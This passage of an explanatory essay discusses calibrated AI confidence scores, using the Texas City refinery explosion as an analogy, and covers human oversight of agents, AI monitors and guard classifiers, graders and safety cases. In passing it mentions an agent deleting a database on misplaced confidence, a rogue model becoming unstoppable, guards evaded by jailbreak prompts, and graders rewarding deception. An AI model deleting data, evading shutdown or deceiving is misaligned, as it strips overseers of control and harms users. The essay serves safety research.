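The transmitter's readings were wrong, probably because it was not calibrated for the liquid's density at operating temperatures. The operator believed them, partly because he thought the level normally dropped as the tower heated up. Hendrycks and Woodside's analogy describes the opposite case, in which people ignore a bad dial.

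The crew got one correct warning, from an alarm set at 7.6 feet. It went off at 3:09 a.m., while the night shift was filling the tower, and stayed on throughout the incident. A second, independent alarm at 7.9 feet failed. Operators probably paid little attention to the first alarm because they often kept the level high on purpose, to keep the furnace from running short of liquid. Over the last 19 startups, including the fatal one, the level passed that alarm's setting 65 times, and crews ran the tower for more than 50 hours with the alarm on.

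The alarm was accurate, since the level was above 7.6 feet each time it came on. But it lacked discrimination, because it came on in harmless startups as well as in the one that killed people. Workers needed a warning that came on only when the level was dangerous, and recalibrating the alarm would not have provided one.

The control system also made the situation hard to understand because the screen that showed how much liquid was leaving the unit did not show how much was coming in. At 10:10 a.m. the instruments showed 20,000 barrels a day entering the tower and 4,100 leaving, although the CSB concluded that probably nothing was leaving. Even if the outflow reading had been correct, the difference of 15,900 barrels a day would have raised the level by roughly 30 feet an hour in a tower of that size. Those flows ruled out a falling level, but the procedure included no instruction to compare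 them and no explanation of how to do so.

By the time the operator tried to drain the tower, it was too late to prevent an overflow. He began opening the outlet valve at 12:42 p.m., and liquid started to flow out at 12:59. But this hot liquid passed through a heat exchanger that warmed the liquid coming in, so the tower heated up faster, and its contents expanded and overflowed. The explosion came about six minutes after the first relief valve opened. The crew learned by radio that the drum was overflowing and closed the furnace's fuel valve five seconds before the explosion, but they had no time to sound the emergency alarm.

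The CSB did not treat the accident as mainly a failure of instruments or operators, and quoted a warning from the investigators of the *Columbia* space shuttle disaster against stopping at the "widget that broke". Operators at Texas City had probably worked 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row, and the only supervisor with experience of the unit had left for a family emergency. The refinery had cut its central training staff from 28 to eight, its procedures were out of date, and the night and day shifts communicated poorly. Workers had reported before the startup that the transmitter was inaccurate, but supervisors decided there was too little time to repair it.

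### What a correct reading would have changed

A correctly calibrated transmitter would presumably have stayed at the top of its scale, since its range ended at nine feet and it could not have shown 158. The operator thought the startup was safe as long as the level remained within the transmitter's range, so a reading at the top of the scale might have led him to open the outlet hours earlier. But he might also have treated that reading as normal, since the liquid had risen above the range in 15 of the 19 startups and stayed there for more than an hour in eight of them.

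If he had opened the outlet in time, the tower would have held much less flammable liquid. Based on its dimensions, the tower would hold about 145,000 gallons at a level of 158 feet, compared with about 6,000 gallons at the 6.5 feet the procedure called for. A correct reading could therefore have greatly reduced the danger that day. But the refinery would still have needed to process the same amount of flammable liquid, and the next startup would again have depended on the instruments and the crew.

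The plant's design would also have stayed the same. Nobody had connected the drum to a flare, which would have burned off escaping vapour safely. BP engineers proposed a flare in 2002, but the company chose a cheaper option. There had already been eight serious releases of flammable material from the stack. BP had also put office trailers as close as 121 feet from the drum, and all 15 people who died were in or near them. None of them were needed for the startup, so they would probably have survived if BP had put the trailers somewhere safer, whatever the transmitter showed.

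The drum's own high-level alarm also failed. The CSB thought that if it had worked, operators might have been able to sound the emergency alarm and some people might have been able to leave the area. Monitoring is meant to reduce exposure in this way.

The most worrying detail for supporters of better displays is that an earlier safety review concluded that overfilling the tower was not a credible scenario because of the transmitter and its alarm. The review treated having these instruments as a reason not to prepare for their failure. A company would repeat this mistake if it left an AI agent with access to live customer records because the agent's confidence scores were well calibrated.

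According to the CSB's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* (2025), the industry has since adopted several new standards. One bans lightweight wooden trailers from hazardous areas, and another requires inherently safer alternatives to releasing flammable material into the air where this could cause a vapour cloud explosion. A third sets out indicators of how well a plant prevents major accidents. BP had relied on its low personal injury rate, which counts slips and falls but is a poor indicator of explosion risk. Better measurement was therefore one of several remedies.

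### Trust and the accuracy of decisions

A confidence score can change how much people trust an AI system without improving their decisions. Suppose an AI model answers 1,000 questions and gets 800 right. It is highly confident in 500 of its answers, of which 475 are right, and less confident in the other 500, of which 325 are right. A person working alone would get 350 right in each group.

If the person follows the model on 500 questions chosen at random, they can expect 400 + 350 = 750 right answers. If they use the confidence scores to follow it only on the half where it is more confident, they can expect 475 + 350 = 825. The person follows the model equally often in both cases, so a survey that measured only how often people followed it would not show the difference of 75 right answers.

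The result changes if the person is also less accurate on the questions where the model is less confident. Suppose the person would get 80% right in the half where the model is confident and 60% in the other half, which still averages 70%. Accepting the model's answer only when it is confident now gives 475 + 300 = 775 right answers, and always accepting it gives 800, so the person would do best to ignore the confidence scores.

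Even a well-calibrated score with good discrimination helps only if the operator has a better option when the model is unsure. The operator might know more about those questions, or be able to look up the answer or postpone the decision. If the operator has none of these options, a warning may only worry them.

Outcomes can also be a misleading measure of whether a display helps. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, give the example of a doctor who examines a photo of a patient's skin and correctly judges melanoma to be the most likely diagnosis. If the patient turns out to have psoriasis, a test of diagnostic accuracy will count this as a mistake, although the doctor made the best judgement the evidence allowed. Such a test also treats all errors equally, although missing a melanoma is much worse than ordering an unnecessary examination.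 A display that led doctors to order more examinations could therefore lower their accuracy and still help their patients.

### How people use a set of possible answers

Hullman and colleagues discuss several studies of people given a "prediction set", a list of possible answers instead of a single answer with a probability. For a photo of a rash, the set might be pityriasis rosea, Lyme disease and a skin lymphoma. Conformal prediction can give such sets the same 95% guarantee as intervals, under the same assumption about the data.

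In an image-labelling study by Zhang and others (2024), some participants chose a label and then checked whether it was in the set, while others used the set to narrow the possibilities as they examined the image. Clinicians interviewed by Lu and others (2022) described using sets to rule out conditions that would make a treatment dangerous, or to identify patients who should stay in hospital. These accounts do not show that the sets improved anyone's decisions.

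Straitouri and Rodriguez (2023) found that people labelled images more accurately when they could choose only from the labels in the prediction set. But this restriction meant they couldn't overrule the system when they preferred a label outside the set. The study is therefore better evidence for limiting people's choices than for showing them uncertainty and trusting them to use it.

These studies predate today's AI agents, and labelling a picture is much simpler than deciding whether to stop an agent halfway through a task. Hullman and colleagues wrote in 2025 that researchers still did not deeply understand how prediction sets work as a decision aid for people.

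### The best form of uncertainty for an ideal decision-maker

The theory is clearer than the experiments, because it can assume that people are rational. Hullman and colleagues define the value of a display as the reduction in expected loss that a rational person can achieve with it:

Value of the display = loss without it − loss with it

Suppose a doctor sees 1,000 patients with suspicious moles, of whom 50 have melanoma. Each referral to a specialist counts as a loss of 1, and each failure to refer a patient with melanoma counts as a loss of 10. If the doctor has no way to tell the patients apart, the best choice is to refer nobody, because the total loss is 500, compared with 1,000 for referring everyone.

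Suppose an AI system now gives 900 of the patients a 1% chance of melanoma and the other 100 a 41% chance, and both figures are accurate. Referral is worthwhile above a 10% chance, so the doctor refers only the 100 patients with a 41% chance. The referrals cost 100, and the nine melanomas missed among the other patients cost 90, for a total of 190. The display is worth 500 − 190 = 310. If the display had shown 8% instead of 41%, the doctor would have referred nobody and it would have been worth nothing.

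Hullman and colleagues argue that a display can give a rational person who relies on it alone nothing more useful than the probability of each outcome given the available information. The person can combine these probabilities with how bad each possible mistake would be and choose the best action. Someone who judges the mistakes differently could use the same probabilities and reach a different decision. This result follows from the definition of a rational decision-maker and is not a finding about how real operators behave.

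The argument can also hold when the probabilities are somewhat miscalibrated. If the possible gains and losses are bounded, the expected calibration error limits how much a person can lose on average by taking the probabilities at face value. This limit rises with the stakes. Hullman and colleagues note that it is loose and that researchers have proposed a tighter measure.

A prediction set is harder to use because it does not show which of its answers are more likely. Hullman and colleagues describe several ways to interpret one, which can lead to different decisions. In one of their examples, a person initially gives A a probability of 1/2, B 1/3 and C 1/6. The system then produces the set {B, C} with 95% coverage.

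Suppose A, B and C are illnesses. Treating a patient for B does 3 units of harm if the patient has C, and treating for C does 2 units if the patient has B. Neither treatment does any harm if the patient has A. Calling in a specialist always counts as 1.2 units of harm. The table shows what three doctors might do.

| How the doctor interprets the set | Resulting beliefs | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the earlier odds between B and C, and leaves 5% for A | B 63%, C 32%, A 5% | Treat for B (expected cost 0.95) |
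| Treats everything in the set as equally likely | B 50%, C 50% | Treat for C (expected cost 1) |
| Prepares for the worst case in the set | None needed | Call in the specialist (cost 1.2) |

The three doctors see the same set and face the same consequences, but each makes a different decision. The first doctor's reasoning seems sensible but relies on a mistaken belief about how the system produces sets. The second ignores useful knowledge about how common the illnesses are.

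The third doctor's approach, preparing for the worst case in the set, has better support. Hullman and colleagues report that Kiyani and others (2025) proved it is the best strategy for a cautious person who wants to limit losses in all but a small share of cases and knows nothing else about how the sets arise. Whether people should be that cautious depends on the decision. It makes sense for a treatment that could kill a patient, but an operator who always prepared for the worst case might never let an agent do anything.

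People can also misread the 95% as the chance that a particular set is right, when it is an average over many cases. For example, a system could include the right answer for 891 of 900 common cases (99%) and only 59 of 100 rare ones (59%), which makes 950 out of 1,000. A doctor treating a rare case would be wrong to rely on the 95%. Hullman and colleagues found that even published research sometimes describes such sets as measuring uncertainty for individual cases, and noted that researchers make similar mistakes about ordinary confidence intervals.

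### When the operator knows something the model does not

Calibrated probabilities may not be enough if the person has relevant information the model lacks. Suppose the AI system assigns an 8% chance of melanoma to 100 patients based on their photos, and eight of them do have it. The system is perfectly calibrated for this group. The doctor asks each patient whether the mole has changed recently, which the photo does not show:

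| | Patients | With melanoma | Chance of melanoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mole has changed | 20 | 7 | 35% |
| Mole has not changed | 80 | 1 | 1.25% |
| All | 100 | 8 | 8% |

A doctor who follows the 8% score refers nobody, because referral is worthwhile only above 10%. All eight melanomas go untreated, for a loss of 80. A doctor who refers the 20 patients whose moles have changed loses 20 on referrals and 10 on the one missed melanoma, or 30 in total. Overruling the score for the right patients therefore leads to a much smaller loss than following it, even though the score is perfectly calibrated.

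In practice the doctor would not have this table and would have to guess how far to raise the 8%. If the photo already shows signs of recent change, the model may have used them, in which case the doctor would count the same evidence twice. Knowing that the model is calibrated would not help, because calibration does not show what evidence the model used.

Hullman and colleagues suggest a stricter standard called multicalibration, which requires probabilities to be accurate within many overlapping groups, not only on average. Ideally, these groups would reflect the person's knowledge as well as the model's. In the example, the doctor would enter whether the mole had changed, and the display would show 35% or 1.25% instead of 8%.

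Where a person's knowledge is too complicated to enter into a computer, the person could give an overall estimate and the system could combine it with its own. Hullman and colleagues express the requirement as

P(y | p_H, p_AI, p) = p

where p_H is the person's estimate, p_AI is the model's, and p is the combined probability shown on the display. It means that among all cases with the same three values, the outcome y occurs with frequency p. For example, suppose the doctor gives an estimate of 30%, the model gives 8%, and the display shows 22%. The display meets the standard if 22% of such patients have melanoma. Meeting it for every combination takes much more data than ordinary calibration, and operators of a new AI agent may have seen very few similar cases.

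This complicates the argument that calibration helps operators. If an operator has no information beyond what the model uses, a calibrated score is safe to follow, but the operator adds little by deciding. Hullman and colleagues expect automation to work best in such cases, and cite many studies in which statistical models outperformed experts on average. They add that an organisation may still want a person to decide, for instance because of legal liability. If the operator has extra information, a human decision is more valuable, but calibration alone no longer makes the score safe to follow.

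The second situation is probably common in the oversight of AI agents. An agent about to delete a database might assign a 99.9% probability to its being a test copy, and that estimate might be calibrated given the information the agent has. An operator who knows that a colleague moved customer records there yesterday should still stop the deletion. The operator needs to know what the agent's confidence is based on, as well as how high it is, to make good use of it.

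### Complacency

People may stop questioning a display that is usually right. More errors can get through as a system improves, because operators see fewer errors and may become less careful. Suppose a system makes 100 errors in 10,000 answers and the operator catches 90, so 10 reach the people who rely on the answers. If developers reduce the errors to 20 but the operator becomes careless and catches only six, 14 get through.

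These numbers are only an illustration, and an operator might stay alert enough to keep most of the benefit. The example still shows that developers cannot predict the effect of a better score by assuming that people will behave as they did before. They have to test the system and its operators together, long enough for habits to form.

Operators can check less often without being complacent. Experienced users of Anthropic's programming agent approve fewer actions but interrupt more often, perhaps because they have learned when to pay attention. An operator who checks only low-confidence answers is using the scores as intended.

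Rudner and Toner warn that uncertainty estimates must not create a false sense of confidence, and they consider it extremely important for operators to understand when and why the estimates may be unreliable. The transmitter at Texas City gave a believable reading when the liquid was far above the range it could measure. An AI system can similarly give a believable confidence score for a situation unlike anything in its training. A display that also showed when a case was unlike the training data would give operators a reason to doubt the score.

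### One operator and many fast agents

The crew at Texas City had about three hours to notice that the tower was overfilling. Operators of AI agents may have much less time. Suppose 1,200 agents, roughly the number that exchanged messages before the attack on Hugging Face, each take one action every ten seconds and ask a person before each irreversible action. If 0.8% of actions are irreversible, as in Anthropic's sample, together they will send about 58 questions a minute.

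A person who needs 30 seconds to answer a question can handle two a minute, so the company would need 29 people to keep up. With only one person, more than 3,300 questions would be waiting after an hour. The operator would have to answer without thinking, allow some actions automatically, or leave most of the agents idle.

Better confidence scores could reduce this burden. If the scores were good enough for agents to ask about only the most doubtful tenth of their irreversible actions, questions would fall to about six a minute, which three people could answer. The reduction depends mostly on the scores' discrimination, and it helps only if the agents are trying to do what the company wants.

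The value of a warning also depends on whether the action goes ahead before the operator responds. If the software blocks the action until a person approves it, a slow response delays the work but does no damage. If the agent goes ahead unless somebody objects, the operator may read an accurate warning after the harm is done. Automated monitors can process warnings faster than people, but they raise false alarms and have other problems.

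Speed matters most when a system could prevent people from stopping it. Hendrycks and Woodside record a criticism of anomaly detection, that detecting a rogue model does not help once the model is "virtually unstoppable". Similarly, an operator can use a confidence display to prevent harm only while they can still switch the system off.

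## Uncertainty in testing and monitoring: support for other safety work

Companies increasingly use AI models to monitor and test other AI models, because people cannot read everything an agent does. Critics of calibration research concede that better uncertainty estimates could help with this. A reviewer could see which of a monitor's warnings deserve attention, and a manager could see how much to trust the tests behind a decision to release a model.

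### Flags for rare events

Suppose a company's agents take 1,000,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful. A second AI model, the monitor, checks each action. It catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 989,901 | 989,911 |

Only about 0.9% of flagged actions are therefore harmful. If the monitor reports 90% confidence on every flag, reviewers who believe it will expect about 9,080 harmful actions but find only 90. They may then stop taking flags seriously, as the crew at Texas City did with their alarm.

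A monitor can be this far off even after careful calibration. If a developer tests it on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless actions, it flags 900 harmful actions and 10 harmless ones, so 99% of its flags are right. The difference comes from how common harm is:

Odds that a flag is right = odds that an action is harmful × (0.90 / 0.01)

In the test, the odds that an action is harmful are 1 to 1, so the odds that a flag is right are 90 to 1. In deployment, the odds that an action is harmful are 1 to 9,999, so the odds that a flag is right fall to about 1 to 111. The monitor has to be calibrated to deployment, but a random sample of 10,000 actions there would contain only one harmful action on average. Checking flags shows reviewers how often flags are right, but it won't reveal the ten harmful actions the monitor missed.

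Relabelling every flag from 90% to 0.9% would correct the reviewers' expectations but wouldn't help them choose which flags to review. The monitor also needs discrimination, meaning that its scores tend to be higher for harmful actions than for harmless ones. Suppose its scores divide the flags into 500 with a 12% chance of harm (60 harmful actions) and 9,589 with a 0.3% chance (30 harmful actions). If reviewers have time for only 500 flags, they will find 60 harmful actions by starting with the highest scores, but only four or five by choosing at random.

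Calibration also helps the company decide when to stop reviewing actions. If each review costs $10 and stopping a harmful action saves $2,000, a review is worthwhile when the chance of harm exceeds 0.5%.

| Flags reviewed | Cost of reviews | Harmful actions stopped | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,089 | $100,890 | 90 | $79,110 |
| Only the 500 with a 12% chance | $5,000 | 60 | $115,000 |

The cheaper policy lets 30 more harmful actions through. If stopping a harmful action saved $20,000, the threshold would be 0.05% and the company should review every flag. Calibrated scores show this trade-off, but the result depends on how much the company values preventing harm.

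Calibration can also change which flags reviewers check first when several monitors share a review team. Suppose one monitor gives its flags 80% confidence and 2% of them are correct, while another gives its flags 60% confidence and 10% are correct. Reviewers who start with the highest scores will check the less accurate monitor's flags first. Calibrating each monitor separately reverses the order.

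In all of these cases the monitor misses the same ten harmful actions. The company could catch some of them by flagging more actions, and calibrated scores would help it estimate how many false alarms that would add, but calibration alone would not catch any of the ten. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, a comparison of 14 safety classifiers, treats the share of harmful content caught as the critical measure because misses are the greater risk.

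### Safety classifiers

Recent measurements show that a calibration figure can provide little information about a monitor. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested AI models as content moderators on about 1,400 items, roughly half of them harmful, from seven datasets. All six general-purpose models were overconfident, with calibration errors between 0.126 and 0.368. The table compares the two with the lowest errors.

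| | Qwen2.5-32B | OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0.126 | 0.127 |
| Harmful items missed | 8.7% | 54.1% |
| Harmless items wrongly flagged | 18.6% | 9.8% |
| Error rate on all items | 13.6% | 32.2% |
| Error rate on the more confident half | 4.4% | 24.7% |

The two models are almost equally well calibrated, but if a company sent people the half of the items each model was less confident about, the remaining half would contain more than five times as many errors with OLMo as with the other model. Hu treats the figures for Qwen2.5-32B as indicative because the model ran in a compressed form on some datasets.

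Hu corrected the models with temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds of each answer by a number T. Llama-3.1-8B, the most overconfident model, needed a T of about 9, which turns 99% confidence into 62%. The correction cut calibration errors by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. It changed none of the models' decisions, because dividing by T never moves a confidence across 50%, and it kept the scores in the same order.

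The correction might not work if the share of harmful items changes. Before the correction, Llama's calibration error was 0.03 on harmful items and 0.73 on harmless ones, because it wrongly flagged 85% of the harmless items. Almost everything an ordinary monitor checks is harmless, so Llama's overall uncorrected error there would be close to 0.73 if the harmless items were similar to Hu's. A value of T chosen on a test where half the items are harmful would probably be wrong for such traffic.

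Hu also tested four "guards", models built specifically to detect unsafe content. Their average calibration error was 0.13 on datasets that did not overlap with their known training data, compared with 0.205 for the general-purpose models. But two of the four missed many harmful items. Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5%, and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%, partly because its rules cover only four types of harm.

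Most of these are small models from 2024, and stronger monitors may do better. A newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-mini, missed 19% of harmful items. Hu could not calculate a comparable calibration error for it because OpenAI's interface does not provide the probabilities.

Deliberate attacks make calibration worse. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study of nine guards, used prompts designed to trick a model into breaking its rules. WildGuard, one of the best guards, scored 92.8% on F1, which combines the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of flags that are right, but its calibration error was 34.9%. A company that relied on WildGuard's confidence to decide which prompts to send to people would have poor guidance when somebody was trying to get past the guard.

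Liu and colleagues also found that some guards based their verdicts on the wrong evidence. When they asked Llama Guard 3 to judge a chatbot's response but left the response blank, it gave an average probability of 63% that the response was safe if the user's question was harmless, and 16% if the question was harmful. Adjusting the probabilities afterwards would not make the guard's verdicts depend on the response.

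### AI graders

Developers also use AI models as graders, often called "judges". *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) describes using them to provide rewards when developers train a model to behave well, and to rank models for decisions about deployment. In the first use, calibration could indirectly help reduce inherent hazards. If a grader wrongly rewards deception, training can make the model more deceptive. A calibrated grader could pass doubtful cases to a person before the reward affects the model. Training would still reduce the hazard directly, while calibration would help by making mistaken rewards less frequent.

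Current graders are not reliable enough for this without correction. In *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Tian, Han and colleagues (2025) found that graders' confidence significantly overstated how often they were right. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) had eight small models estimate the probability that an answer was right in eight kinds of task, from mathematics to summarising text. They then tested whether a correction fitted on one task would work on another.

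| Correction | Average calibration error | Cases made worse |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.393 | – |
| Platt scaling, fitted on another task | 0.371 | 34% |
| Temperature scaling, fitted on another task | 0.281 | 13% |
| Temperature scaling, fitted on 16 answers from the same task | 0.254 | 9% |

Platt scaling multiplies the log-odds by one number and adds another, so it can also correct a grader that is too generous or too strict overall. A case counts as worse if the Brier score rises. Checking 16 answers from the new task was more useful than reusing a correction from another task, but the average error was still large, at 0.254. Temperature scaling left the AUROC at 0.61, so the graders remained poor at separating right answers from wrong ones.

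Corrections fitted on another task did more harm to better graders, which had less to correct. Among four somewhat larger models, Platt scaling fitted on another task made results worse in 55% of cases. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it raised the average Brier score by 0.052, while Platt scaling fitted on 16 answers from the same task lowered it by 0.052. Afrin and Shihab call this trend suggestive because they tested only one such advanced model.

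They also prove that a developer cannot guarantee calibration on a new task without checking some answers or making assumptions about the task. For example, a grader might give every answer the same score whether 25% or 75% of the answers are right. The developer can't tell from the scores which case is true, so any corrected probability must be wrong by at least 25 percentage points in one of them.

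Correcting a grader's scores can also lead to worse decisions. In one test, a program accepted answers that the grader rated at 50% or higher and received a fixed penalty for each answer it didn't accept. Platt scaling fitted on the other tasks pushed many scores below the threshold, so the program accepted 37% of answers instead of 74%, and its average penalty rose from 0.507 to 0.728.

Checking answers also has limits. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) proposes a way to calibrate graders within groups of cases, but warns that the method may not protect groups missing from the calibration data and that it inherits the flaws of its human labels. Any such data would lack cases of AI deception that nobody has seen before.

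### What a test result inherits from its grader

Suppose a company runs 1,000 tests to see whether a model deceives people, and an AI grader labels 30 of the transcripts deceptive. The company reports a deception rate of 3%. Since the 1,000 tests are a sample, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 4%. This statistical uncertainty would exist even if the grader never made a mistake.

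The grader's mistakes add another source of error, because the reported rate depends on both the deception it catches and the honest transcripts it wrongly labels:

Reported rate = true rate × share of deception caught + (1 − true rate) × share of honest transcripts labelled deceptive

Several very different true rates can produce the same reported 3%:

| Share of deception caught | Honest transcripts labelled deceptive | True rate |
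|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 3% |
| 70% | 1% | 2.9% |
| 50% | 0% | 6% |
| 90% | 3% | 0% |

With 100,000 tests, the confidence interval would shrink to about 2.9% to 3.1%, but the table would stay the same. The company can find out which row applies only by comparing the grader's labels with more reliable ones. Without that comparison, the narrow interval makes the result look much more certain than it is.

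The confidence a grader expresses about a single transcript is a third quantity, and it can improve the test result if it is calibrated. Suppose the grader gives 100 transcripts a 25% chance of being deceptive and the other 900 a 0.5% chance. No transcript reaches 50%, so a company that counted only likely cases would report no deception. Adding up the probabilities gives an estimate of 25 + 4.5 = 29.5 deceptive transcripts, or about 3%.

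The grader's calibration limits how accurate this estimate can be. Afrin and Shihab prove that the gap between the average score and the true rate is never larger than the calibration error. With a calibration error of 0.02, an estimate of 3% is therefore wrong by at most two percentage points, so the true rate is between 1% and 5% (before allowing for the limited number of tests). An error of 0.393, the uncorrected average in their experiment, would make the estimate almost worthless.

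A few reliable labels can be enough to improve a grader, but measuring how good it is requires many more. Afrin and Shihab calculate that a developer would need about 1,266 labelled examples per task to estimate the averages in their method to within 0.05 with high confidence. With 16 examples, the margin of error was at least 0.44.

### Safety cases and decisions to release

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that the British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and that Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include them in their safety frameworks.

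Feakins and colleagues criticise AI safety cases for arguing that a system is safe because its developer could not find problems. They point out that aircraft engines are safe because of engineering decisions throughout development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash".

Statistics supports their criticism. If a company runs 300 tests and finds no harmful behaviour, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, because a model with that rate would pass all 300 tests about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). If the grader catches only half of the harmful behaviour, the true rate could be as high as about 2%. To rule out a rate above one in 10,000, as in the monitoring example, the company would need about 30,000 tests with no failures, even with a perfect grader.

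Test conditions may also differ from real use. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, note that testers may give a model less computing power, fewer attempts or weaker tools than it will later have, and that small differences in the prompt can change the results. They add that capability tests measure what a model can do, not the risk it poses. To estimate risk, a developer must also consider who will use the model, which safeguards will work and how much damage a failure could do.

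Suppose a company will release a model only if fewer than 1% of dangerous requests get a harmful answer. The model refuses 95% of these requests, and a monitor catches 90% of harmful answers. If the two safeguards fail independently, 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5% get through, and the model passes. But if the monitor catches only half of the harmful answers in real use, 2.5% get through. If the tricks that defeat the model's refusals also defeat the monitor, as many as 5% could get through.

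The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI requires a safety margin for uncertainties, including limits in the tests, safeguards that people may get around, and abilities that the model may gain after testing. Ziosi and colleagues found that AI companies' own frameworks often leave this margin out. The companies also mostly set their own thresholds and base them on capabilities rather than risk. In American aviation, by contrast, a government agency decides what rate of catastrophic accidents is acceptable.

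Ziosi and colleagues warn that reporting risk as a single score can hide uncertainty and create false precision. A manager who sees "0.5%" would probably approve the release, while one who sees "0.5%, or up to 5% if both safeguards share a weakness" would ask for more tests. They consider it an open problem to present such estimates usefully without hiding the uncertainty. Research on interpretable uncertainty addresses a similar problem for individual predictions.

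Calibration research helps less with the most serious risks. Developers can compare a monitor's confidence with thousands of reviewed flags, but they have no past catastrophes against which to check an estimated 0.1% chance that people will lose control of an AI system. Ziosi and colleagues note that loss of control is hard to measure for this reason. Expert judgement can help where data is missing, though its limits for advanced AI have not been studied enough.

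Safety cases can also give a false sense of safety, since they cannot rule out dangers nobody has thought of. Reviewers at Texas City made a similar mistake when they dismissed the risk of overfilling because the tower had instruments.

Feakins and colleagues, like Kletz, want engineers to eliminate hazards where they can before controlling the rest. A named person or organisation then decides whether to accept the remaining risk. Good uncertainty estimates help most with that decision, since whoever accepts a risk needs to know how large it might be. A company might also delay releasing a hazardous model because of these estimates, which would reduce people's exposure to it.

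However, a decision about public release may come too late. Ziosi and colleagues point out that companies often use their most advanced systems internally first, and that outsiders know little about how they decide to do so. The attack on Hugging Face happened during a test, so a safety case limited to public release would not have covered it.

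## How calibration relates to capability and to honesty

Calibration research adds little to safety if models become better calibrated simply by becoming more capable. It could increase the danger it is supposed to reduce if better calibration makes models more capable. Hendrycks and Woodside think that some methods for raising general capability also improve calibration, while others harm it, such as mixup, which trains a model on blends of two examples. They expect calibration research to leave capability unchanged by default. How strongly the figures support these views depends on which measure of calibration researchers use.

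### What the Brier score measures

A little algebra splits the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, into its components. Take a group of answers to which a model gives the same confidence q, and suppose that a share a of them is right. Each right answer contributes (1 − q)² and each wrong one contributes q², so the group's average is

a(1 − q)² + (1 − a)q² = (q − a)² + a(1 − a)

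The first part, (q − a)², is zero if the group is perfectly calibrated. The second part depends only on how often the answers are right. Averaging over all the groups gives

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + variability

Here the calibration error is the average of the squared gaps. Resolution is the average squared distance between each group's accuracy and the model's overall accuracy, so it is high when the model's confidence separates answers that are mostly right from answers that are mostly wrong. Variability is the overall accuracy multiplied by the overall error rate. The table gives these values for the model from the first section, which gave 600 answers at 90% confidence (70% right) and 400 at 60% confidence (55% right).

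| Component | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0.6 × (0.90 − 0.70)² + 0.4 × (0.60 − 0.55)² | 0.0250 |
| Resolution | 0.6 × (0.70 − 0.64)² + 0.4 × (0.55 − 0.64)² | 0.0054 |
| Variability | 0.64 × 0.36 | 0.2304 |

The total is 0.0250 − 0.0054 + 0.2304 = 0.25, and variability makes up most of it.

In weather forecasting, variability depends only on the weather. If it rains on 30% of days, variability is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 for every forecaster. A forecaster who says "30%" every day scores 0.21. One who accurately gives a 60% chance on 40 days out of 100 and a 10% chance on the other 60 has a resolution of 0.06, and so scores 0.21 − 0.06 = 0.15.

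A model that rates its own answers is in a different position, because the outcome is whether the answer is right. The variability term therefore changes with the model's accuracy. Suppose four models each give all their answers the same confidence:

| Model | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Gap | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 65% | 0.05 | 0.243 |
| B | 70% | 85% | 0.15 | 0.233 |
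| C | 80% | 82% | 0.02 | 0.160 |
| D | 90% | 99% | 0.09 | 0.098 |

The Brier score ranks the models in order of accuracy, although model A is better calibrated than model D. A developer who reported the improvement in score from A to D as progress in calibration would be mistaking a gain in knowledge for a gain in calibration. Hendrycks and Woodside warn about the score for this reason, saying that it correlates with accuracy much more strongly than the expected calibration error or the root-mean-square error does.

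The relationship reverses on very hard tests. A calibrated model that is right 10% of the time has a variability of 0.09, while one that is right half the time has 0.25, so the weaker model gets the better score. This happens only when the Brier score covers a single answer and the model's confidence in it. Another version adds up the squared errors for every option in a multiple-choice question. A model that spreads its probability evenly over four options scores 0.75, and a model certain of the right option scores 0.

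### Whether more capable models are better calibrated

Calibration error can also fall just because a model becomes more accurate. Suppose a model assigns 95% confidence to every answer. If its accuracy on a hard test rises from 10% to 50%, its calibration error falls from 85 percentage points to 45, even though its confidence scores still don't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

Something like this may explain part of the progress on *Humanity's Last Exam*, because the most accurate model's calibration error was about what it would have been if the model had stated 94% confidence on every question. The second-ranked model's result is harder to explain this way. Its accuracy was 46.5%, so to get its calibration error of 20% it would have had to state about 67% confidence on every question, which means it must have been less confident overall than the most accurate model.

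On easy tests, higher accuracy can instead increase calibration error. A model that states 80% confidence and is right 85% of the time has a gap of 5 points. If its accuracy rises to 95% and its confidence stays the same, the gap grows to 15 points. Since models tend to be overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones, a correlation between capability and calibration error partly reflects the difficulty of the test.

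Comparing models of similar accuracy avoids this problem. In such comparisons, calibration differs greatly between the second- and third-ranked models on *Humanity's Last Exam*, and between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on ConfidenceBench. Training on human feedback also made GPT-4's calibration worse, even though developers use it to make models more useful. General progress therefore hasn't reliably produced good calibration.

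The evidence for anomaly detection is similar. Hendrycks and Mazeika compared how accurately models classified images with how well they detected anomalies. More accurate models generally detected anomalies better, but some methods improved detection without substantially affecting capability. According to Hendrycks and Woodside, extending the trend to perfect accuracy would still leave anomaly detection far from solved.

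Some questions also remain uncertain even when a model knows more. Hendrycks and Woodside want future models to be calibrated on questions that are inherently uncertain, or that would take too much computing power to answer. A very capable model might get every question on today's tests right and still need to estimate the chance of a war or the side effects of a new drug. Nobody could check those estimates against correct answers at the time.

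### How better confidence can make a model more capable

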